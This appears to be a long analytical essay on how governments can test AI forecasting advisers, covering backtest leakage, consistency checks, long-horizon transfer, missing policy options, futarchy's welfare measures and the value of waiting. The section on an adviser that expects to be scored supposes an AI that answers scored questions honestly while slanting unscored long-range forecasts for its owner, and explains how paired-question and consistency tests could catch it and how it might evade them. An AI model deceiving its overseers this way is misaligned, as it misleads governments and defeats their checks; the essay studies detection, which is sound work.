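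Researchers are also testing forecasts of causal effects in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can save a game, change one decision and play on many times from the same point to measure how much that decision changes the results. No government can replay events this way to test a law. The experiments can at least show whether a system that forecasts well also distinguishes an effect from a correlation, though the game may be much simpler than politics.

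### Testing on past events

A set of 785 policy questions would take years to resolve, so developers often test their systems on events that have already happened. They give the model only information from before a chosen date and score its forecasts immediately. This method, called backtesting, can make a system look better than it is in several ways.

If a model is tested on past events, its training data may already include the outcomes. Instructing it to disregard them doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when researchers tried this. Choosing events from after the training data ends is safer, though developers' stated cut-off dates aren't always reliable.

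The answer can also leak through web search. Chandak and colleagues cite Paleka and co-authors (2025), who found that date filters don't solve this problem. A website may update an article after its publication date, and the order of search results can reflect what happened later. Murphy used four layers of protection, including a language model that looked for leaks, but a later check still found information from after the cut-off in 1.5 per cent of the remaining search results. If leaks were independent, a system that read 20 results per question would see at least one leak on about a quarter of the questions, although many leaks wouldn't reveal the answer.

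The choice of questions can give answers away too. Suppose a developer in 2027 collects resolved questions of the form "Will this country pass an access law before 2035?" Nearly all of them will have resolved as yes, because a question like this can't resolve as no until 2035. A system that always predicted yes would get an excellent score. Paleka and co-authors also found that forecasting platforms have too many questions on American politics, and that each concentrates on particular subjects, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket. A good average score on these questions may be little evidence of skill at forecasting technology regulation.

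*AI forecasting in 2026* describes an early claim that a language model had beaten a human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 on 177 past questions. The researchers had applied Platt scaling to the model but not to the crowd, and the result didn't hold up on other questions. By the earlier formula, a test would need nearly 12,000 questions just to reduce the margin of error to the size of that gap.

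Some researchers now replace live search with a fixed archive of dated news. Forecast-Dojo, for example, has 18.8 million articles and lets a model read only those from before each forecast date. This makes backtests repeatable and more trustworthy, but many commercial systems get less careful testing. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots for *Programming Prescience* and found their testing "opportunistic and piecemeal". A government choosing an adviser should therefore rely mainly on forecasts that the adviser registered before the events.

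### Checks that need no outcome

Some faults in an adviser's forecasts can be found before any of the questions resolve. Probabilities have to obey certain rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. If the forecasts break a rule, someone who could bet with the adviser at those probabilities could choose a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

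Suppose the adviser says there is a 30 per cent chance that the access law will be in force, and a 70 per cent chance of an incident if the law is in force. The chance of both should be 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, or 21 per cent. When the analyst asks for the chance of both in a separate conversation, the adviser says 27 per cent. The table shows how many cents a bettor would make from three bets at these prices, each on a contract that pays a dollar.

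| Bet | Law and incident | Law, no incident | No law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a contract on "law and incident" for 27 cents | −73 | +27 | +27 |
| Buy a contract on an incident if the law is in force, for 70 cents | +30 | −70 | 0 (void) |
| Buy seven-tenths of a contract on the law, for 21 cents | +49 | +49 | −21 |
| Total | +6 | +6 | +6 |

The bettor's guaranteed 6 cents is the size of the adviser's inconsistency.

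Paleka et al. (2025) tested language models on a selection of such rules and found that the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, went further and calculated the largest profit that any combination of bets could guarantee. They asked 15 models about the next day's returns on a range of shares, with each question in a separate session. One model gave a 0.4000 chance that a return would fall between zero and one standard deviation below zero, and a 0.3833 chance that it would fall between zero and one standard deviation above. It gave a 0.8167 chance for the whole range, although the two parts add up to 0.7833.

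The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 per cent of the amount staked for the most consistent model to 20 per cent for the least. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings were very similar, so checking consistency may be an easy way to screen out weak models. It is less useful for choosing between two strong ones. It also can't replace scoring because, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly consistent.

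The other results matter more for strategic advice. The models were less consistent on questions that linked two shares or several days, and a tree of conditional forecasts consists mostly of such links. Adding a news headline also made forecasts less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency tenfold. The analyst should therefore test the adviser with the long, untidy background documents that ministers supply.

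### From next year's events to 2050

If the adviser passes all these tests on questions that resolve within a year, the government still has to decide how much those results support the adviser's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of a permanent loss of control by 2050.

Accuracy usually improves as an event gets closer. When the models in Forecast-Dojo could search the news, their average Brier score fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's history to 0.606 in the last third. (Most of these events had several possible outcomes, so the scores aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.) Without search, their accuracy stayed flat. This suggests that much of the improvement came from fresh news, which can't help much with an event 24 years away.

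Some skill at short-term forecasting should carry over to long-term forecasting. Looking up how often similar things have happened, avoiding overconfidence and keeping probabilities consistent should help however far ahead the forecast looks. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on short-run news questions also made its long-term predictions more consistent, though consistent predictions can still be wrong. Alexander mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but it tested people, not AI systems.

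Other habits may transfer badly. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that short-run forecasters learn to expect slow change, which may mislead them over longer periods. The standard instructions for Metaculus's own bots include the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on things staying as they are. If something has a 5 per cent chance of changing each year, "no change" is a good forecast for next year, but the chance of at least one change over 25 years is 72 per cent. A forecaster could work this out, but one who relied on habit would be badly wrong and get hardly any feedback before it was too late.

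AI progress may be a case of this. According to Alexander, both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) that year, which he counts as another miss. Some experts reply that AI capabilities rise together, so these misses may amount to one large error instead of many separate ones. That is a fair statistical point, but if a government's question is about AI, the same error could still affect every part of the adviser's answer.

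The analyst can at least measure how the adviser's advantage changes with the length of the forecast. Suppose it beats the baseline by 0.03 on questions that resolve in a month, 0.02 at six months and 0.01 at a year. She would then have no good reason to assume any advantage at 24 years. If the advantage stayed the same out to three years, she could trust the longer forecasts somewhat more, though she would still be extrapolating from three years to 24.

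### Accurate forecasts and better decisions

More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. Suppose the true chance of a shutdown failure is 16 per cent with the access requirement and 24 per cent without it, as in the evaluator example. The requirement then lowers the risk by 8 points, which exceeds the government's 5-point threshold.

| Adviser | With the requirement | Without it | Benefit | Choice | Expected Brier penalty from the error |
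|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 22% | 4 points | Voluntary access (wrong) | 0.0004 |
| B | 26% | 34% | 8 points | Requirement (right) | 0.0100 |

Adviser B's expected penalty from error is 25 times as large, but B gives the right advice because its forecasts for both options are wrong by the same amount. The Brier score measures the error in each forecast, while the decision depends on the difference between the two forecasts. The government sees the result of only one option, so it can't score that difference directly.

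Trading profits are imperfect evidence of good decisions, partly because people tend to report the most spectacular successes. The Hindustan Times reports that the AI company FutureSearch gained 6 per cent on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi between June and September, and that a developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. Traders can also skip questions they find hard, which ministers often can't do.

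AI forecasters already have customers outside finance. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one company, Mantic, has worked for the British government and gives a large American firm scenarios for how regulation might develop. These contracts are evidence of demand, but not that the forecasts helped customers make better decisions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that learning how to use accurate forecasts may now be harder than producing them.

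A government could test whether an AI adviser's forecasts improve small, frequent decisions, such as which factories to inspect. It would give the forecasts to a random half of its inspectors and compare how many serious faults each half found. This would directly measure the value of the advice, which depends partly on whether inspectors pay attention to it. The test wouldn't work for a one-off decision such as a single access law, and success with inspections would be only modest evidence that the adviser could help with national strategy.

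### An adviser that expects to be scored

A track record describes how the adviser behaves on scored questions, which are easy to recognise because they have a deadline, a named source and a rule for void results. A minister's request for a strategy paper has none of these, so the adviser may answer it differently.

An AI adviser can do worse in use than in a tournament without any intention to deceive, because its tournament entry may have relied on extra software. In one Metaculus tournament, prize-winning bots made an average of 28 calls to language models for each question, while the other bots averaged 7. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that the software built around the models was equivalent to about nine months of progress in the models themselves. A ministry that chooses an adviser for its tournament results and then asks the underlying chatbot for a strategy is consulting a weaker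 system than the one that earned those results.

Deliberate differences would be harder to deal with. Suppose the adviser belongs to a company that the access law would bind. It could build an excellent record by forecasting honestly on every question that will resolve soon, while reporting a 2 per cent chance of losing control by 2050 when its best estimate is 5 per cent. No outcome would expose this in time. Scoring more questions wouldn't help, because the adviser would answer those honestly too.

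The analyst can look for such behaviour by asking each question in two forms, once as a formal forecasting question that promises a score and once in passing within a longer piece of advice. She uses separate sessions so that the adviser can't match its answers. This takes far fewer questions than scoring does, because she compares the adviser's answers with each other and doesn't need to wait for outcomes. If the adviser lowers its unscored forecasts by 3 percentage points on average, and the differences between paired answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, about 22 independent questions would reveal the difference 80 per cent of the time.

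She can also check the adviser's forecast for 2050 against its other forecasts. Its forecasts for a serious incident, and for the risk of losing control with and without one, together imply 5 per cent, so a forecast of 2 per cent would contradict them. An adviser that wanted to mislead could also lower the two conditional forecasts, since neither will resolve before 2050. But it would have to do so consistently across many separate sessions, and most of the models in Andrews and Sarkar's study were inconsistent even on simple questions about share prices.

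Both tests fail if the adviser recognises them and gives the same slanted answer each time. The analyst can make this less likely by using real requests from ministers, with their original documents, and by later scoring a random sample of the resolvable forecasts in the adviser's papers. If the adviser can't tell which of these will be scored, it has a reason to take care over all of them. This doesn't protect the forecast for 2050, because the adviser can work out that nobody will score it for decades.

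## Options and framings that forecasts take as given

An adviser can build an excellent record by answering other people's questions. Those questions list the options and state the goal, and conditional forecasts only compare the listed options under that goal. Scores won't show that the best option is missing from the list or that the goal describes the wrong problem, and an adviser who noticed either flaw would get no credit for it.

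In the evaluator example, the chance of a serious incident is 50 per cent with the access law and 60 per cent without it. Suppose there is also an option nobody has listed, a containment rule that would let AI agents reach computers other than their developer's only through a checkpoint that logs every connection and can cut it off. The rule would cost about as much as the access law and would lower the chance of an incident to 35 per cent.

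### What a missing option costs

One adviser forecasts the results of the two listed options exactly. Another also forecasts a third option, the containment rule, but each of its three forecasts is off by 7 percentage points.

| | Access law | No law | Containment rule | Government's choice | True chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 60% | 35% | | |
| Exact adviser | 50% | 60% | Not listed | Access law | 50% |
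| Rough adviser | 57% | 53% | 42% | Containment rule | 35% |

The rough adviser even ranks the two listed options in the wrong order, yet the government ends up with 15 points less risk than it does with the exact adviser. The exact adviser can't close this gap by forecasting better, because its forecasts already have no errors.

The government would reject the containment rule only if the rough adviser put it above 53 per cent, which is more than 18 points too high. It would then choose no law and end up 10 points worse off than with the exact adviser. If the rough adviser had been right about the two listed options, overestimating the containment rule by more than 15 points would only have sent the government back to the access law. If every forecast may be wrong by up to *e* points in either direction, the containment rule is certain to look best as long as *e* is below 7.5, because 2*e*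 is then less than 15.

Random errors do little harm in this example. A government that picked one of the three options at random would face an average risk of (50 + 60 + 35) / 3 = 48.3 per cent, slightly less than the 50 per cent it would face with perfect forecasts of only the first two.

But that is only because the third option really is good. Suppose the containment rule would drive customers to cheaper, less careful agents, so that the true risk under it was 65 per cent, but the adviser forecast 45. The government would choose the rule and face a risk 15 points higher than under the access law. A longer list of options helps only if the forecasts are accurate enough to rule out bad additions.

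Because the Brier score favours predictable options, it can penalise an adviser for finding a better one. Suppose the listed options carry risks of 80 and 90 per cent and an adviser thinks of one that carries 50 per cent. If the government adopts it, the risk falls by 30 percentage points, but the adviser's expected penalty rises from 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An adviser that cared only about its score would therefore not suggest the new option.

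### Decisions with one option

Many real decision makers start with fewer options than this government. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, studied 356 decisions by managers in American and Canadian organisations, about a quarter of them public agencies. He interviewed the people involved, classified how they had set a direction and found a solution, and followed each decision for two years. In 223 of the decisions (63 per cent), managers settled on a ready-made solution early and considered no others.

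One of Nutt's cases is an air-conditioning manufacturer that agreed to develop a part for a solar heat pump during an energy crisis. The firm spent eight years looking for a suitable material and never found one. The chief executive didn't consider redesigning the pump without the part, or other ways to heat and cool homes efficiently. A forecaster who said every year that the firm wouldn't find the material would have been right every time, but wouldn't have helped the firm find a better product.

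Managers developed several options in fewer than 20 per cent of the decisions. Those decisions succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the rest. The study is much better evidence that single-option decisions are common than that a second option makes them succeed. Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation was still using it after two years, so a harmful policy that stayed in force would count. At most 71 decisions had several options, so the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. Managers with more time or money may also have developed more options and carried out their choices better.

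### Objectives and options that people leave out

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney (2021) advises managers to define the decision and identify all the objectives it should achieve before they create alternatives. He calls this value-focused thinking. It relies on distinguishing fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which help to achieve something else. "Let outsiders test models during training" is a means objective. Asking why the government wants it leads to "fewer serious incidents", and asking what else would reduce incidents could lead to the containment rule.

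People are bad at listing their own objectives. In three studies reported in *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important personal decision. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and matched these with what they had written.

| Decision | Participants | Objectives ticked | Already on their own list | Missed |
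|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of business degree (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choice of business degree (weekend students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choice of summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The internship students were still making their choice and had a week to think about it, but they missed just as much. Because a long list might tempt people to tick things they don't care about, these students later rated each objective from 1 to 9. The objectives they had missed averaged 6.8, and the ones they had listed averaged 7.4. Mentoring other employees, an objective the researchers had added as a check, got 2.9. The weekend students ranked their objectives a week later, and 35 per cent of them had not written down the one they ranked first.

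Executives did no better at listing their objectives. Keeney interviewed 12 leaders of a new software company owned by Seagate, a maker of disc drives, about what the company should achieve. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, and they agreed that it represented the company's aims. On average, each had named only 14. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that such omissions lead to worse decisions.

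The same seems to be true of options. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people identified fewer than half of their alternatives in important personal decisions, and that the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they named. In four further studies, prompting people with objectives helped them come up with more and better alternatives.

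Some ways of asking people for more objectives work much better than others. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship. The students listed an average of 6.4 each, then tried again under different instructions.

| Instruction for the second try | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 |
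| People usually miss more than half: add any more you can | 2.77 |
| The same warning: add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same warning: add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same warning: add at least nine | 4.87 |

On average, the students rated the additions as highly as their first answers. In another of the experiments, students who began with four sample objectives missed 10.8 that mattered to them, compared with 7.9 for students who began with a blank page. A minister should therefore write her own list before reading the AI adviser's, which might narrow her thinking in the same way. The analyst can also warn the adviser that its list is incomplete and ask for nine more options. A language model will nearly always supply nine, though, so getting nine is little evidence that any are worth having.

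The analyst can estimate the number of missing options with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the adviser lists 12 worthwhile options and a group of officials separately lists 10, with 4 on both lists. The adviser found 4 of the officials' 10, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all worthwhile options, there are 12 / 0.4 = 30 in total. The two lists together contain 18, so about 12 are missing. The real number is probably higher, because obvious options tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

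### When the problem statement selects the solution

Rittel and Webber, the planning theorists who denied that policies can be correct or false, also argued that stating a planning problem already selects its solution. They called such problems "wicked". One of their examples is street crime, which people may blame on too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity. Each explanation points to a different remedy. A planner needs some idea of a solution to know which facts to collect, so she can't finish describing the problem before she looks for solutions.

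The access law fits this pattern:

| Explanation of the incidents | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|
| Nobody outside the developers sees flaws in time | Outside evaluators |
| Agents can reach too many other people's computers | The containment rule |
| Developers don't pay for the damage | Legal liability |

Nutt describes a case in which the wrong explanation did harm. Ohio's Department of Claims faced a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits, which its director attributed to slow handling. His staff began to process similar claims in batches, but the backlog grew until a claim took a year. The director then found by chance a loophole in the law that had unintentionally made it easier to qualify. He told the legislature, which closed it. Someone could have accurately forecast how much batching would speed up processing without asking why so many claims were arriving.

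But competing explanations usually imply different predictions, which weakens Rittel and Webber's conclusion. If incidents happen because nobody sees flaws in time, most should involve flaws that a test during training would have caught. If they happen because agents have too much access, many should involve flaws that the developers already knew about. The analyst can ask for forecasts of how many incidents will be of each kind. She can also list all three remedies and ask for the chance of an incident under each, so that people need not choose the remedy that the first description brings to mind first.

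Forecasts can also suggest that a description is wrong. If forecasters had expected the Ohio backlog to keep growing with or without batches, that would have been a reason to look for another cause. Similarly, a 50 per cent chance of a serious incident under the better of two options suggests that the government should look for other options. These checks don't help when people disagree about what counts as success, for example when one minister fears incidents and another fears that a few companies will control AI.

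Several researchers now think the label "wicked" has done more harm than good. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, reject the concept and argue that policy researchers had better accounts of public problems before 1973. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* accepts that templates and simple rules can't easily solve complex problems, but blames the concept for spreading an outdated pessimism about the social sciences. The policy experts surveyed in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* thought that few problems, if any, had all the features of a wicked one.

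That survey is a good reason not to treat every policy question as hopeless, but it doesn't refute the specific point about problem statements, since a problem could have that feature without the others. *Wicked Problems*, a paper on how to characterise such problems, argues against treating any fixed set of features as definitive. It is therefore useful for a forecaster to ask whether this particular description has kept a good option off the list.

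### Letting anyone add an option

Futarchy's answer to missing options is to let anyone propose a policy, although working markets charge proposers or screen them. The mathematics of adding an option to a running market is less settled. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, point out that designs for markets with an automated market maker (a program that always quotes a price) normally assume that the operator fixes the possible outcomes before trading starts. They set four conditions for letting traders add a proposition later:

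- Adding one should cost something, to deter spam.
- It shouldn't change existing prices.
- It shouldn't change what traders could get by selling what they already hold.
- Its starting price should make sense to an ordinary trader.

A new yes-or-no proposition that is unrelated to the others can meet the last three. It splits every existing outcome into two equal halves, one where the proposition is true and one where it is false. The old prices stay the same, and the new proposition starts at 50 cents. Each addition doubles the number of outcomes, so 20 propositions produce more than a million. Propositions with logical links to existing ones are harder to add. Brown and McCormick also tried to reward traders for revealing their reasons, but couldn't find a way that fitted the market and didn't invite attacks.

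A new policy option is usually related to the old ones. Once the containment rule is on the list, the government will pass the access law only if containment looks worse. Bets on the access law are then more likely to be void, and traders would infer something different about the world from its passing, so the price of those bets may have to change.

The starting price can also affect which option is chosen. If a decision market opened each new option at a 50 per cent risk of an incident, a containment rule that nobody had traded on would tie with the access law. If the listed options instead stood at 60 and 70 per cent, the containment rule would win even though nobody had examined it. The government should therefore require a minimum amount of trading before a new option can be chosen.

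### Paying for a better option

People also need a reason to share good ideas. Suppose the government pays whoever proposes a new option that wins $10,000 for each percentage point by which its forecast risk is below the average for the other options. The forecast risks under the access law and under no law average 55 per cent, and the risk under the containment rule is 35 per cent, so the rule's proposer earns $200,000.

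She can increase her payment by also proposing useless options. If she adds three, each with a forecast risk of 80 per cent, the average risk of the alternatives to her idea rises to (50 + 60 + 3 × 80) / 5 = 70 per cent, and she collects $350,000 for the same idea.

The government can stop this by comparing the winner with the best option already on the list. The containment rule then earns $150,000 however many bad options are listed. But this comparison gives whoever writes the first list a reason to leave out good options. If an official omits the access law, the best option left on the list is no law, at 60 per cent, and a friend who then proposes the containment rule collects $250,000 instead of $150,000. Anyone who helps to write the first list, and anyone connected with them, should therefore be ineligible for the reward.

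The proposer can also try to talk the forecasters into a lower number for her own option, since each point is worth $10,000. The government could remove this temptation by paying on the outcome:

payment = $1,000,000 × (0.50 − outcome),

where 0.50 is the forecast for the access law, and the outcome is 1 if there is an incident and 0 if there isn't. The proposer of the winning option gains $500,000 if there is no incident and owes $500,000 if there is one. With a true risk of 35 per cent, she expects 0.65 × 500,000 − 0.35 × 500,000 = $150,000, as before. If she believed that the true risk was above 50 per cent, she would expect to lose money and wouldn't want the government to choose her option.

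Few people could afford to owe half a million dollars. The proposer would still gain by inflating the forecast for the access law, because that forecast will be void if her option wins. Raising it from 50 to 58 per cent would earn her another $80,000. The government can prevent this by setting that forecast before it invites proposals. It must also deduct each option's costs when it calculates the payment, or the highest payment will go to whoever proposes a ban on all AI agents.

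### Options from language models

An AI adviser can write fifty policy options in a minute for forecasters to compare, but it is harder to tell whether the last forty-five add anything to the first five.

Research on idea generation suggests that much of such a list would be repetition. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic in computer science and found only about 200 distinct ones. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea assigned at random. Reviewers' scores then fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's lead disappeared. This is a bad sign for policy options, because forecasters would compare them before any are carried out,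 which is when the model's research ideas looked best.

People who get ideas from the same model also tend to end up with similar ones. In an experiment by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (*ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, 2025), people invented a toy from a brick and a fan, and nine of those who used ChatGPT independently chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Romasanta, Thomas and Levina's finding that models give similar business advice is closer to the policy case. But their models chose between options that the researchers gave them, so the finding is only indirect evidence about the options that models would propose.

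None of these studies tested whether a model can find a good policy that officials have missed, and newer models may produce more varied ideas. A ministry could test this cheaply by mixing a model's options with its officials' options, hiding who wrote each one, and counting how often the forecasters' favourite was an option only the model had proposed.

Long lists also create a statistical problem, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose the adviser proposes ten options that are exactly as good as the access law, each with a true risk of 50 per cent. If the forecasts have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest of the ten will average about 35 per cent. A lucky forecast for a mediocre option can therefore look the same as an accurate forecast for the containment rule.

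The analyst can tell them apart by asking new forecasters, who haven't seen the first numbers, to assess only the winner. If it won by luck, their forecasts should average 50 per cent. If it really is the containment rule, they should average about 35 per cent. The check fails if the new forecasters are copies of the same model, because they may repeat the first error.

### Scenarios as a source of questions

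Writing scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the future might unfold, is another way to find what a list leaves out. Scenario planners usually avoid probabilities, because they want to loosen people's assumptions rather than predict. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners first imagine several very different futures, then write questions that will resolve soon and whose answers would show which future is getting closer. Forecasters put probabilities on the answers.

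One scenario for the access law might be that most break-ins come from AI models that anyone can download and run at home. The law wouldn't apply to these users, because it covers only developers on the government's list. The forecasts of 50 and 60 per cent would miss these break-ins too, because a serious incident counts only if a listed developer's agent caused it. The analyst could therefore ask forecasters whether more than half of the AI break-ins that the national cyber security agency confirms in 2027 will involve agents that no listed developer runs. If forecasters thought this likely, the government would have reason to redraft both the law and the original question before the vote.

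However, scenarios can distort probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that when experts worked through detailed scenarios, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes often added up to well over 1. A vivid story makes its ending seem more likely, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely. The analyst should therefore use scenarios only to find questions, and get the probabilities from people who didn't write the scenarios. She should also invite some of the access law's opponents to write scenarios, since they have the most reason to look for futures in which it fails.

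## Goals, timing and reasons that probabilities do not carry

A government can choose badly even when it has listed every good option and has an accurate forecast for each. The forecasts may measure success by a goal that leaves out something people care about. They may be made as if the decision were final, when the government could wait or change course. If the government doesn't know the reasons for a forecast, it can't tell when the forecast is out of date.

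### One measure for many values

Futarchy shows the problem with goals most clearly, because it uses markets to choose policies by a single number. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) calls this number GDP+. In its simplest version, GDP+ is the average, over all future years, of the square root of each year's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces), with slightly less weight on each later year.

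Another version adds up the square roots of GDP for separate groups of citizens. If a poor group's GDP is 100 and a rich group's is 400, the square roots are 10 and 20. Another 21 units would raise the total by 1 if they went to the poor group and by 0.52 if they went to the rich one. The formula therefore gives growth among the poor about twice the weight of growth among the rich, which is a value judgement.

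Hanson would let elected representatives add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness to the welfare measure, and give some weight to foreigners and animals. *Futarchy* calls the system ideologically neutral because it could lead to extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters want, but it is neutral only between values that the measure can include.

In *Re: Voting and Idea Futures*, an early mailing-list exchange, Peter McCluskey suspected that markets would have forecast slightly higher GDP if the United States had bombed a randomly chosen side in the Bosnian war than if it had done nothing. He still objected to the policy, because GDP is a poor measure of pain, death and people's control over their own destiny. His correspondent replied that pain and death should lower output anyway, and doubted that adding freedom to the measure would change this decision.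 But a death lowers output only by what the victim would have produced, so a pensioner's death would hardly reduce GDP.

Adding missing values to a measure is harder than naming them. According to *Beyond GDP*, a 2009 commission criticised GDP for neglecting health and environmental quality but offered no clear alternative. The project it describes asked Americans how many dollars they would have to be paid to give up various tangible and intangible things. A government could instead ask people how happy they are, but *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, warns that the answers would become political statements because people who opposed the government might call themselves unhappy to make it look bad.

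Hanson replies that legislators can build the measure gradually. They would start with GDP, compare each proposed change with the current version on real and hypothetical choices, and keep the version whose mistakes were more tolerable. For values that are hard to measure, such as the beauty of city centres, several independent commissions could rank cities and the measure could use the median ranking.

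He credits McCluskey with a more radical method. Officials would collect hypothetical choices between national outcomes, and juries or the legislature would later decide a few of them, picked at random. Traders would bet on which formula would best match those decisions, and the government would use the formula traders favoured. People could then score the formula itself, but only against what the juries or legislators wanted.

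### When people disagree about the goal

In the evaluator example, suppose everyone accepts that the chance of a serious incident is 50 per cent with the access law and 60 per cent without it. They also accept that compliance costs will drive out some developers, raising the chance that three or fewer companies will be training leading AI models in 2030 from 35 per cent to 40 per cent. One minister thinks this concentration of power would be half as bad as a serious incident, and another thinks three times as bad.

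| Weight on concentration | Harm with the law | Harm without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 | 60 + 0.5 × 35 = 77.5 | Law |
| 3 | 50 + 3 × 40 = 170 | 60 + 3 × 35 = 165 | No law |

Both ministers have used the forecasts correctly, and better forecasts wouldn't make them agree. The forecasts do narrow their argument to whether concentration would be more than twice as bad as an incident. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson recommends using one standard measure for nearly all big decisions. This would at least stop the government from choosing a new weight for each law to get the answer it wanted.

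The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. The first minister may care little about concentration because she believes that large companies are easier to supervise. The analyst can turn that belief into another forecast, and the minister may change the weight she gives concentration after seeing the result. Cowen also complains that governing is too complex for prediction markets. In *Cowen Disses Futarchy*, Hanson replies that people could say the same of voting. That is a fair reply about complexity, but it doesn't show how to separate values from beliefs.

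### Values that people discover later

People also discover new values after they have chosen how to measure welfare. To address this, Hanson proposes a second market that could veto a policy if it clearly forecasts that the policy will lower welfare under the definition the government will be using a year later.

Suppose the access law improves welfare by 2 points on today's measure. Some traders notice that evaluators could read private conversations in the training data. They see a 30 per cent chance that the legislature will add privacy to the measure within a year. On that revised measure, the law would lower welfare by 8 points. The second market would then forecast a change of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −1 point, which could block the law.

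This is a clever way to use foresight about values, but it works only if someone notices the omission beforehand and the legislature would correct it within the year. Hanson also accepts that it might give more power to representatives who privately know which changes are coming.

Demski's *Futarchy Fix* argues that a prediction market needs a slower, more trusted source of knowledge to settle its bets. People betting on fundamental physics, for example, would have to bet on what a trusted journal will publish. Similarly, the veto market can forecast which values the legislature will adopt, but not whether it should adopt them.

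### When waiting beats both options

A strategy is usually a plan that changes with events, but the forecasts for the evaluator decision compare two fixed actions. The chance of a shutdown failure is 16 per cent if the government requires access and 24 per cent if access stays voluntary. The government considers the cost of the requirement as bad as 5 extra percentage points of risk, so requiring access scores 21 and leaving it voluntary scores 24, where lower is better.

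Now suppose the government could first try the requirement at one developer for six months, and this trial would show for certain whether required access would be useful everywhere. If required access wouldn't be useful, voluntary access wouldn't be either, so the chance of a failure would be 30 per cent under both options.

| What the trial shows | Chance | Require access | Leave it voluntary | Better choice |
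|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access would be useful | 70% | 10 + 5 = 15 | 21.4 | Require |
| Access would not be useful | 30% | 30 + 5 = 35 | 30 | Voluntary |
| Average if the government decides now | | 21 | 24 | Require |

(The 21.4 follows from the averaging rule, because the two voluntary figures have to average 24.)

If the government decides after the trial, its expected score is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 30 = 19.5. This is 1.5 points better than requiring access now, because there is a 30 per cent chance that waiting avoids the 5 points useless access would add. If the delay adds 1 point of risk, waiting scores 20.5 and still beats both original options. If it adds more than 1.5 points, the government should require access now.

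The government could do better still with a reversible law, requiring access immediately and repealing the law after six months if access proved useless. If the costs are spread evenly over two years, a useless law would add only 1.25 points before its repeal, and the plan would score 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 31.25 = 19.9. But if there were only an even chance that parliament would repeal a useless law, the score would be 20.4, about the same as for waiting.

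### Forecasting a whole plan

A conditional forecast can cover all this if its condition is a plan instead of a single action. Hanson suggests something similar for decisions too small to evaluate one at a time in a national market. Someone could propose a rule for deciding on all stadiums instead of proposing one stadium. He also expects market prices to favor reversing a bad decision as soon as traders learn it was bad. That helps less if a developer has already moved abroad and won't return after the reversal.

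The difficulty is the number of possible plans. Suppose the government has two choices at each stage and learns one of two things before the next. The table shows how many forecasts of the final outcome it would need, one for each path through the tree, and how many complete plans it could follow.

| Decisions in a row | Forecasts of the final outcome | Possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
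| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 32 | 128 |
| 4 | 128 | 32,768 |

The analyst can avoid comparing all 32,768 plans by working backwards from the last decision and keeping only the better choice at each point. This requires the 128 forecasts and some forecasts of what the government will learn along the way. An AI adviser could supply them all in minutes. But the government will follow only one path, so at most one of the 128 will get a score.

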